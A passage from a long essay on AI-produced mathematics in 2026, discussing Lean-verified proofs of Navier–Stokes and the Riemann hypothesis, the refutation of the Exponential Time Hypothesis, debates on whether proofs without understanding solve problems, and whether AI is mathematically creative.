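2. A Lean proof makes it certain that a theorem is true, but it need not contain ideas that anyone can grasp.
3. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof, and it is not clear that it also supplied an intelligible one.
4. OpenAI has therefore answered the Navier–Stokes question, but it is not clear that it has solved the problem.

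They also explain that few people worried about this before AI because no mathematician could write an enormously complicated valid proof without first understanding the ideas that made it work. With AI, someone can have such a proof without that understanding.

The Navier–Stokes proof soon provided more evidence that a proof can be checked without being fully understood. According to Torres's summary in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but a reader who gets stuck in the 160-page paper can't assume that a machine has checked the difficult passage. The paper is still partly intelligible, since a few paragraphs are enough to describe its collapsing vortex and the ripples around it.

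The definition in step 1 needs the most defense. De Toffoli and Duede point to the Clay Mathematics Institute, which says it asks for a proof "because a proof gives not only certitude, but also understanding". That explains why the institute wants a proof, but it doesn't follow that a proof without understanding leaves the problem unsolved. Ordinary usage suggests that such a proof does solve the problem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computation to prove the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. Many mathematicians disliked the proof, but hardly any would call the problem open today.

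The objection to the other assumption is that mathematicians also develop concepts and theories, ask new questions, connect distant fields and teach. De Toffoli and Duede note that this would remain true even if AI produced perfectly intelligible proofs.

### Understanding and reliability

De Toffoli and Duede draw on a quarrel from the early 1990s, which was about physicists rather than machines. *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), by the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe, who later co-edited *The Millennium Prize Problems*, and the topologist Frank Quinn, raised concerns about mathematicians who have a grand idea but no full proof. The paper compares proof to experiment in the natural sciences and gives it two purposes. Proof makes claims reliable, and the act of finding one often yields new insights as a by-product. On this account, people who receive a finished proof from a machine may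 miss much of the insight that comes from searching for it.

Jaffe and Quinn describe what happens when mathematicians neglect reliability. The Italian school of algebraic geometry collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation, and in 1946 André Weil still felt he had to defend his interest in the subject. Henri Poincaré founded modern topology in 1895 with a highly intuitive paper, and 15 or 20 years passed before others could really build on it. Part of the explanation is that mathematicians don't reward the same result twice, so once somebody has claimed a theorem, others gain little by filling in its details, and the result is what Jaffe and Quinn call a "dead area".

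One of their examples was William Thurston, who announced a theorem about the geometry of Haken manifolds, a large class of three-dimensional spaces, but never published the full proof. They wrote that for many researchers this became "a roadblock rather than an inspiration".

Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems are one means to it. He thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four-color theorem had little to do with doubts about its correctness. People wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He compared them to people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list.

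Thurston also said that within a subfield, one person can often explain a major new proof to another in minutes, while a talk on it takes an hour and the paper runs to 15 or 20 pages that take hours or days to read. In conversation people draw, gesture and interrupt, but on paper they must translate their ideas into symbols that readers translate back. Tao had a similar experience in September, when Buckmaster explained key ideas of the forced Euler blow-up to him by phone. Tao called it a refreshing change from communication by AI.

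Two episodes from Thurston's career bear on this debate. As a young man he quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. He wrote them up in a conventional style that was hard to follow without his background. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject, and graduate students stopped studying it, although many approachable questions remained. People told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. With Haken manifolds, he instead sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, concentrated on teaching his ways of thinking, and was slow to publish theorems he could already prove. This let others earn credit, and the field grew.

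Admirers now quote Thurston's essay as a general statement about mathematics, but *Mathematical Illustration* (October 2026) notes that he was defending his own work against Jaffe and Quinn, and that people often forget this context. His position was also more moderate than it can sound today. He did not want to weaken standards of proof. He called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being, because people checked proofs well enough, but he expected mathematicians to use computer programs to write them "in not too many years".

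Jaffe and Quinn were not persuaded by Thurston. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they praised his account of teaching and teamwork but thought he had avoided the purpose of proof in the written record, which is to make results reliable. Lean now makes results reliable to a degree that neither side imagined, without meeting Thurston's demand.

### What Tao wants from problem solving

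Tao (2026) based his essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* on his July congress lecture and dated it 18 August, three weeks before OpenAI's announcement. He observes that people argue endlessly about what AI can do in mathematics because the claim leaves so much unspecified: *some* tools will do *some* research tasks, at *some* cost, with *some* supervision and *some* rate of success. He therefore adopts a working hypothesis that AI will reasonably soon do a reasonable fraction of research-level tasks at a reasonable cost. He asks readers to assume this, whether or not they believe or want it, and to consider what mathematicians would then be trying to achieve.

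He cites one set of test results, from the First Proof project, which counts Mohammed Abouzaid, whom AFP interviewed, among its authors. Working mathematicians contributed ten research-level problems that they had solved but whose solutions had never appeared online. The project gave these to four AI systems built on models that were public on 28 May, and experts refereed the results for correctness and clarity. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revision, with computing costs of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. That total combines all four systems, so any one of them may have done worse, but the models were already out of date when Tao's essay appeared.

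For Tao, solving open problems was only one of many goals, along with building theories, training students and sustaining a community. These goals used to advance together. Somebody who solved a hard problem usually invented a technique, which others learned and textbooks later covered, so the number of solved problems was a fair proxy for overall progress. Tao expects AI to make this proxy unreliable, following Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. His reasons are that generative models are good at producing whatever looks satisfactory, and that AI companies earn money and attention from achievements that are easy to quote.

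To find out what mathematicians really want from problem solving, he starts with the obvious goal and keeps adding to it.

| Goal | Why it is not enough |
| --- | --- |
| Solve as many open problems as possible | People send in a steady stream of wrong solutions |
| Also verify the solutions | Nobody may understand a verified proof |
| Also communicate them clearly | Other mathematicians may not take up the ideas |
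| Also have the community digest and accept them | The result may stay outside the theory that students learn |
| Also build them into the definitive theory of the field | Tao stops here, but marks this version with a question mark |

AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry through the new ones. Tao expects this to improve, but he thinks a proof can also be too polished. A human author who struggled with a step tends to leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or a lemma written with unusual care, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. Tao reproduces a page by the analyst Jean Bourgain that he covered with frustrated notes as a young man. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

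The last stage is the slowest, and Tao considers it the most valuable. Mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, connect it to related results and find "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI depends on this work because the models learned from the theories it produced.

His rule of thumb is therefore that authors should publish a result only if they can show that they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it. He writes that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a machine has verified it. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, the Fields medalist Martin Hairer follows a similar discipline in his own work by trying to break the argument, tracing its sources and rewriting it in his own words.

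Tao's version is easier to defend than De Toffoli and Duede's because it doesn't depend on the meaning of "solve". A result can pass the first two stages and still be far from the fourth.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Exactly such a result arrived on 20 November. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, is about the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers s for which the sum has no finite value. The hypothesis states that, apart from "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, ζ(s) is zero only where the real part of s is ½. The zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, about 130 more than the actual 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for primes below x is less than (√x · ln x) / (8π), except for small x.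 This limit is about 550 when x is a million.

Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean archive of about 17 million lines that he had made with Claude (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Reading the archive nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. Alpöge released no written proof. He first said that it ran to more than 250,000 pages of unreadable "slop". Three days later he admitted that this figure was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages, most of them probably unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

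Checking the proof took a day. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answers them in turn.

- Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? The statement was already in Mathlib, the community's shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
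- Does the code compile? Dozens of people ran it successfully.
- Does it prove that statement, and not a subtly altered one? Two comparison programs confirmed that it does.
- Is every step valid? Lean's own checking program accepted the proof, and so did several others that different people had written in different programming languages.

According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, anyone who accepts set theory can prove formally that two of the additional checkers never accept an invalid proof. Claude wrote the core of one of them, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) (roughly, "Lean and Mathlib jointly confirm that the Riemann proof passes formal verification"). That would be a concern if the result depended on that checker alone, but the other checkers agree. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous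 problem* that the proof could be wrong only if all these programs had unnoticed bugs at once. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" and looked forward to work that would explain the new ideas.

Machines confirmed all the details of the Riemann proof before experts had absorbed its ideas, which reverses the usual order. Thurston recounts that when Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, experts quickly believed it because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Tao listed the day's three announcements in order of how "digested" they were and put the Riemann proof last, after the two blow-up proofs for fluids.

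The proof is partly understood, though. Alpöge spent months steering Claude, and within days an independent website had mapped the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and summarizes them in three sentences. Roughly, the hard part is an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers that holds throughout arbitrarily late ranges. A zero to the right of the critical line would make those sums exceed the bound, so no zeros lie there. The zeta function's zeros are symmetric about the line, so none lie to the left either. A number theorist can follow that outline, but the bound depends on a vast body of technical machinery. Tao once told an interviewer that mathematicians prize this problem because they expect its solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Williams reports that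 the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains either.

Hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the reverse case, a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and a second expert had already spent months going through it. In an update some eight hours afterward, Vakil reported that readers had used AI models to find problems in the argument. The draft is readable, but nobody can rely on it until Masullo repairs those problems.

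### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Understanding came much faster in theoretical computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false values for n variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables, such as "x or y or not z". There are 2ⁿ choices, which is more than 10³⁰ for n = 100. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, every method needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0.

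In late October OpenAI refuted it, and Anthropic followed with its own refutation. Lance Fortnow gives the details in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from factors that grow much more slowly, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)).

The fraction log log n / √log n tends to zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. The fraction falls very slowly, though. With natural logarithms and no constants, it is about 0.71 when n is a million and still 0.36 when n is 10¹⁰⁰. The algorithm matters for what it implies about the limits of computation, not for practical uses such as scheduling airplanes.

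The refutation came with a Lean proof, and Fortnow wrote that he had not verified it himself but thought it safe to consider the hypothesis "toast". Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted follow-up proofs that same week, each giving up some speed for simplicity. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the result. Bernardo Subercaseaux had already drawn a new consequence from it, about how fast an ordinary computer can imitate one that can guess. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to study the proof with OpenAI. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a still simpler refutation from a month later.

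People had an intelligible proof almost at once, if the test is whether they could explain and reuse its ideas. But conditions in this case were favorable. The problem was famous, the argument was short enough for one person to rework in days, and experts badly wanted to know where their intuition had gone wrong. The Riemann proof also concerns a famous problem and interests experts, but at 17 million lines it is too long for anyone to rework in a week.

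### What an unexplained answer is worth

Both cases support the main objection to De Toffoli and Duede, which is that an answer is already knowledge if it is certain. Williams notes that hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Every theorem of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis holds, then X" now establishes X, whether or not anybody understands why the hypothesis holds. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had the opposite effect. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many tasks are hard, such as that finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network of n points takes exponential time. Those deductions are still valid, but they no longer show that the tasks are hard. Even Thurston conceded that people sometimes want a result just "so that they can quote it and rely on it".

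De Toffoli and Duede do not deny this, and they call the Lean proof of Navier–Stokes a genuine and important contribution. The remaining disagreement is largely about what "solved" means. They would also have to say how much understanding a solution requires, and who must have it. Jaffe and Quinn cite an estimate of 15,000 journal pages for the classification of finite simple groups, which many people proved in pieces. If one person had to understand the whole of a solution, the classification would not count either. The Riemann proof may one day qualify if it is enough for a community to understand the parts between them.

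A related objection is that understanding can come later, as it did for the Exponential Time Hypothesis and, through a different proof, for the unforced Euler equations. But somebody has to do this work, and the quarrel of the 1990s shows why people might not. Jaffe and Quinn's dead areas lacked rigor and Thurston's foliations lacked explanation, but both emptied because newcomers saw little credit left to earn. Someone who spends a year explaining an AI proof of a minor conjecture can't expect the many grateful readers that O'Donnell could.

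AI may also come to explain proofs better than people do. Tao largely grants this because his working hypothesis implies it. His worry about excessive polish seems a weak reply, since a reader could ask a model to mark the hard steps or describe the approaches that failed. AI models quickly found problems in Masullo's draft, which suggests they can already help people read a long proof. Tao has a stronger point about the time it takes to absorb even a perfect explanation. A company can buy more proofs by running more computers, but it can't buy more hours of expert attention in the same way.

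### From scarce proofs to abundant ones

Tao describes the change as a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance. Journals, prizes, hiring criteria and rules of priority date from a time when new proofs were rare and hard to produce. When AI makes proofs plentiful, they accumulate faster than people can verify them, and backlogs also form in writing up verified proofs readably, refereeing the papers and absorbing published work into the field. Tao calls this "proof indigestion". Some of it predates AI, since the literature was already growing and referees were already overworked.

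By August the website that collects Paul Erdős's problems had dozens of AI-generated submissions. Many are probably correct, but no expert had volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them, and some submitters said they were not qualified to do so. OpenAI followed with a mass release in October. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) counts 372 results in its 719 PDF files, with poor attribution and some errors serious enough for a retraction. She argues that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, including which steps are new and which are well known. A human author who ignored this would get a request to revise or a rejection, and she sees no reason to treat a company differently. Buzzard noted that, as of 12 November, nobody had run the full set of Lean checks on many of these results.

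If a journal had two experts each spend one week on every one of the 372 results, refereeing this one release from one company would take 744 weeks, or about 14 years, of full-time work. Referees are volunteers who get almost no credit.

Formal proofs can replace part of a referee's work. Jaffe and Quinn feared that even a few serious errors in the literature would force everyone to spend far more time on checking, and requiring authors to submit a Lean proof could prevent that. Referees would still have to decide whether the formal statement is the intended one, whether the result matters, who deserves credit for its ideas and whether anybody could learn from the text. Tao suggests that journals let software reject papers that lack verification or attribution, or are incoherently written, before a person sees them. He does not think such filters can replace human referees.

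He would also like mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining, refereeing and writing textbooks. Thurston complained in 1994 about the emphasis on "theorem-credits", so good arguments alone have evidently not changed what mathematicians reward. Cheap machine proofs may have more effect, because if a machine can settle a research problem for a few hundred dollars, as in the First Proof tests, a hiring committee will learn less about a candidate from her having settled one.

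## Whether AI systems are creative in mathematics

Mohammed Abouzaid doubts that AI widens the range of ideas people can explore, while Amit Sahai sees new ideas in its output. They may partly be talking about different things, because mathematicians use the word "creative" for at least four kinds of achievement:

- Combining known methods: seeing that results or techniques from separate places solve a problem when put together.
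- Finding an unexpected counterexample: producing a single case that shows a general claim to be false when most experts believed it.
- Inventing a new method: devising a tool that no earlier proof contained.
- Theory-building: making new definitions, concepts and frameworks, as opposed to answering a question already stated.

In June, Tao still envisioned people doing the creative work while AI did most of the technical grunt work. Willison (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum article on this approach, which Tao calls "big mathematics". Large groups of humans and machines would divide complex tasks between them. By June, however, an AI model had already produced a result that was hard to describe as grunt work.

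### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and two unit equilateral triangles that share a side give five. In a large square grid with neighboring points distance 1 apart, each point away from the edge is distance 1 from four others, which makes about 2n pairs in total.

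Erdős improved on this by shrinking the grid until a longer step has length 1. A step of a squares across and b squares up has length √(a² + b²). Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², there are 16 steps of length √65, counting all directions. A large grid shrunk by a factor of √65 therefore has about 8n pairs at distance 1. Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs, and the best choice gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the exponent must approach 1 as n grows. Refuting the conjecture requires arrangements of arbitrarily many points with more than n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero.

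In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI was testing the general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems and had not trained it specifically for mathematics. The counterexample uses algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the ordinary whole numbers.

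That connection is less strange than it sounds. Consider numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Among them, 65 breaks up further than usual:

65 = (2 + i)(2 − i)(3 + 2i)(3 − 2i).

Multiplying (2 + i) by (3 + 2i) gives 4 + 7i, and 4² + 7² = 65. Multiplying (2 + i) by (3 − 2i) gives 8 − i, and 8² + 1² = 65. With these numbers, a person can find the ways to write 65 as a sum of two squares from its factors, without a search. Carl Friedrich Gauss studied such numbers in 1832 while working on something else. Defining a number system like this and working out its rules is theory-building, whereas applying the theory that grew out of it to Erdős's problem is a combination of known methods. The May result was such a combination, and also a counterexample that few people had expected.

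Mathematicians treated the idea as new. The Decoder reports that human researchers adapted the core of the proof a week later and used it to disprove another major conjecture. This counts against Abouzaid's claim, because the proof gave people something new to explore.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The July counterexample is harder to judge. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as

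F(x, y) = (x, y + x²).

This map has an inverse that also consists of polynomials, (u, v) ↦ (u, v − u²). The map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere. Any polynomial map with a polynomial inverse must have a determinant that is a nonzero constant. The 1939 conjecture was that, conversely, any polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. This is easy to prove with one variable, because a polynomial whose derivative is a nonzero constant a has the form ax + b, and its inverse is (y − b)/a.

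Disproving the conjecture takes only one map that has a constant determinant and sends two different points to the same place. Anyone can check such a map by multiplying out the determinant and substituting the two points. Howlett, in *The summer AI ate math*, calls the one that Anthropic's model found a "tweet-length equation". Fortune (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge posted it during the World Cup final and that others had verified it before Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning.

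Like the new Hadamard matrices, the formula shows little about how the model found it. The model may have had an insight into which maps were promising, tried a great many, or both. This makes the Jacobian result weaker evidence of creativity than the unit distance result, even though it settled a more famous question. The unit distance proof at least contained a technique that others could use.

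### The skeptical case

Skeptics can point out that a language model has read far more mathematics than any person, and that much of its apparent originality may come from combining what different people wrote. The early record supports them. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved in the months after October 2025, mostly by finding existing solutions in the literature. In many other cases, the models combined known theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two, a model produced an original proof with little human input.

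A result about the Riemann hypothesis is an even clearer case of combination. Before Alpöge's full proof in November, mathematicians knew that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. Claude raised this bound to 67.2%. Anthropic explains that Claude combined a result by Aryan and one by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with work by Bombieri, including a paper from 2000. Claude set up a quadratic form, a type of quadratic expression in many variables, in which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off it contribute negative ones. It then applied an inequality that bounds the number of independent directions from below. The simplest inequality of this type is about ordinary numbers. If some numbers add up to S and their squares add up to Q, at least S²/Q of them are nonzero. For example, if S = 10 and Q = 20, at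 least five are nonzero. Mathematicians already understood each of these ingredients, but nobody had combined them.

The Navier–Stokes proof fits the skeptical case too, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had opened the route through an outside force years before.

The usual reply is that human mathematicians also recombine existing results. If recombination doesn't count as creative, most published mathematics isn't creative either. A doctoral student who had combined Aryan's result with Bombieri's and raised the bound by 25 points would have had an excellent thesis, and her examiners would not have objected to her use of published work. Buckmaster and Alpöge also built on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and a week after the May result, people built on a machine's proof.

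This reply is effective against the claim that AI merely recombines existing ideas. It is less effective against the narrower claim that the models succeed because they have read so much and would fail where the literature lacks a necessary piece. If the narrower claim is right, problems that need something new will still be left to people. To test it, researchers would need to check whether any of a large number of AI results contain a tool that didn't exist before.

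### The size of OpenAI's October release

OpenAI released many results on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an internal model produced them, using an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. The announcement gives no total and refers readers to a public repository. Different totals have circulated, partly because people counted different things.

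*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) and *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) both report that the repository had 722 papers on 372 problems. According to OpenAI, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems*, 2026).

| Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| About 4,000 | Problems the model attempted |
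| 722 | Papers in the release |
| 719 | PDF files that Huiberts found, which some reports took for solved problems |
| 372, or "more than 350" | Problems on which OpenAI reported a full or partial result |
| About 234 (63% of 372) | Problems that OpenAI reported as fully solved |
| About 100 (27% of 372) | Problems of which OpenAI reported solving special cases |
| 78 (21% of 372) | Results that are counterexamples |

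The three papers missing from Huiberts's count may be the three proofs that OpenAI had withdrawn by 10 October. The model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted and made some progress on another 3%. This is remarkable for research problems that experts had left open, but there was no reported result for roughly nine out of ten.

The release is useful for judging creativity because most of it involved little human steering. When someone like Alpöge spends months working with a model, it is difficult to say whose ideas are in the proof. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, blogging as Persiflage (2026), says he doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success is skill with AI systems and how much is access to better models and more computing power. But Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to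 OpenAI, most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other prompts contained a hint.

### Looking for new methods

Three of the October results show how hard it is to say what is new in a proof.

The model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing region at the edge of the strip where they might lie. Since the zeros are symmetric, the theorem excludes them from a quarter of the strip. Leech and colleagues quote Calegari's remark that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. The advance was huge, but it was made mostly from known methods. The 199-page paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible,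 although it also proves a new sieve, a device for counting the numbers that remain after multiples of small primes are removed.

In the second case, the model took a different route from the one people had been trying. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question for fractions was still open. One natural approach was to find an equation that has a solution in fractions exactly when a given number is whole. An algorithm for fractions could then also handle whole numbers, which is impossible. Nobody could find such an equation, and Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof doesn't use one. The proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

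The best evidence of a new tool comes from the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed. Suppose that each of many variables takes a whole-number value from 0 to 6, and that the values must meet a list of demands such as x − y = 3, where 7 counts as 0. If some choice of values meets every demand, it is easy to find by guessing the value of one variable and using the demands to work out the others. This method fails if even a few demands must go unmet. Roughly, the conjecture is that with enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell lists where 99% of the demands can be met together from lists where at most 1% can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. If the conjecture is true, then for many practical optimization problems it is also NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard technique does.

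Proofs in this area usually write the values in a code, a redundant form that lets a test detect most errors by reading only a few places. The standard "long code" records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about a value, so for 10 possible values it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries. OpenAI's proof uses a different code. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who has spent much of her career on the conjecture. She described it as "a completely new bizarre code" and called its recursive construction "alien craziness". The proof has a Lean certificate, which confirms that the code works.

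Moshkovitz is well placed to recognize a new code, and her reaction is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model only rearranges what it has read. But she was writing on the night of the release and had not yet understood the proof. She still suspected that a more natural proof exists using a known code, which would mean the problem required less originality than the model showed.

She and the model also reversed Tao's division of labor that evening. The model supplied the unfamiliar idea, and she did the tedious work of finding out what it was. The paper was so badly written that she had to ask another AI model to gather claims from all over it.

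DeMillo and Lipton would give the model little credit for any of this. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that a theorem should be believed only after people have read, criticized, generalized and absorbed it. They call the October papers "dead logical artifacts". Their standard is too strict for judging whether a theorem is true, since Lean can establish that, but it seems reasonable for judging methods. A trick that works once becomes a method when others can use it on their own problems. The unit distance technique passed this test within a week. The new code had not passed it on the night Moshkovitz described it, and it may be too strange for people to adopt easily.

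### What a count of solved problems shows

Individual examples may be cherry-picked. To avoid this, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a December analysis on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, regardless of whether AI has solved them. Of the top 100, mathematicians or AI had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

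The analysis also tests the common suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in the October release was almost the same, at 21%, though the two samples overlap. The comparison doesn't support the suspicion, but the difference between a fifth and a quarter is probably too small to mean much. If AI had resolved 60 of the 300 problems, for instance, the difference would be three problems.

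Such a count measures how much AI has solved, not how creative the solutions are. A general proof may use only known techniques, while a counterexample may need a new idea, so the share of counterexamples is little evidence of originality. Ranking problems by mentions in papers also favors famous, clearly stated questions. A definition that opens up a new subject solves no problem on the list, so the ranking would miss it until other people had asked questions about it. The count also doesn't separate what AI did alone from what people did with a great deal of AI help. djbinder discusses both kinds of result together, and the Riemann proof had human help.

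### Schneier's verdict in August

In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), written before most of these results existed, the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author argued that AI has limits. Their evidence included the May and July counterexamples and the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each of which solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem.

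They sorted AI's successes into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. They thought an expert in algebraic number theory who looked for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture would probably have found one, but that nobody with that background had a reason to look. An AI model has no such specialty, so it tried. The two called choosing the right direction and noticing an unexpected connection "forms of creativity". But they considered the results relatively easy to obtain, and the models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

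Within three months, much of this was out of date. A whole community of specialists had been working on the Unique Games Conjecture, so it was not low-hanging fruit. Its proof fits neither of their categories, because it is not a counterexample and it contains a code that Moshkovitz had never seen. The comparison with experienced mathematicians also fails if it is about answering precisely stated questions, though it may still hold for the other work mathematicians do.

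Their claim that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem has held up better. A bizarre code is a tool for one proof, and nobody has shown that it is part of a wider theory. The Riemann proof may contain such a framework, but people have not finished reading it, which is partly why the claim still stands. They guessed that AI would be capable of this type of creativity "sooner rather than later".

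### Building theories

The mathematician David Bessis, who left academia to found a machine-learning company, gives a good example of theory-building from his own work in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). He describes his second-best theorem as "shockingly easy to prove". Once the preliminaries are right, the proof takes only a few pages of fairly ordinary algebra, and the preliminaries are easier still. His achievement was finding a setting in which the result became easy. An AI model given the finished definitions could probably have proved the theorem at once, but it would not have had to invent them, as Bessis did.

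Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist in the independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about its October release, has predicted that AI may also come to build theories and definitions.

AI systems may take longer to learn to produce good definitions than to prove theorems, because much less feedback is available for training. Lean can check whether a model's proofs are correct millions of times a day. A definition has to be judged by its usefulness, which may take mathematicians decades to determine. The Gaussian integers were useful in 1832, but Gauss could not have known that they would matter for counting distances between points.

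Still, some feedback is available now. One could give a model a library of known theorems and reward any new definition that makes many of their proofs shorter. The numbers a + bi would do well on this test, because they replace a search for sums of two squares with a short multiplication. The test would favor concepts that tidy up existing mathematics over ones that lead somewhere new, so it would be an imperfect guide. But Gowers's forecast doesn't require a machine that judges definitions perfectly, since human mathematicians don't do that either. And any definition that makes a machine's own proofs easier would be worth its while to invent. (Whether AI can also ask good questions is a further matter.)

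### Elliptic curve ranks and the limits of search

The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows what AI can do with an existing method and how much it may leave undone. An elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B, and number theorists want to know its rational points, where x and y are both fractions. For example, the curve y² = x³ − 2 has the rational point (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent line there has slope 27/10 and meets the curve again at another rational point, (129/100, 383/1000). Repeating such steps, and reflecting points in the horizontal axis, produces every rational point on this curve from the first one, so its rank is 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on.

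High ranks are rare. In 2006 Noam Elkies sliced a certain K3 surface and found among the slices a curve with rank at least 28, beating the previous record of 24. According to Quanta Magazine, experts expected a burst of new records, but none came for nearly two decades. The next record, a curve with rank at least 29, came in August 2024.

AI then sped up the search. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reported in September 2026 that Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell had used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within a few days. Their prompt was relatively simple, though both know this field well. By November the record was a curve of rank at least 32, with one coefficient of more than 70 digits. The number theorist Andrej Dujella's website credits it to Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Li.

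Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, covered these records on 19 November under the headline "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits". The AI-assisted searches used the technique Elkies had pioneered 20 years earlier. They took it further than people had and worked much faster, but neither people nor machines had replaced it with a better one.

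Even with the new curves, the larger question of whether ranks can grow without limit remains open. Each record shows that any limit must be at least that high, but no list of individual curves, however long, can establish whether a limit exists. That will take an argument about infinitely many curves at once, which neither mathematicians nor AI models have found.

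## Who poses the questions, and whether good ones can run out

An argument that settles whether elliptic curve ranks have a limit will probably be useful elsewhere. Many mathematicians take some comfort in questions like this, because even if machines write the proofs, people will still decide what to ask. Tao is less comforted, because he thinks people find good questions mainly by struggling with older ones.

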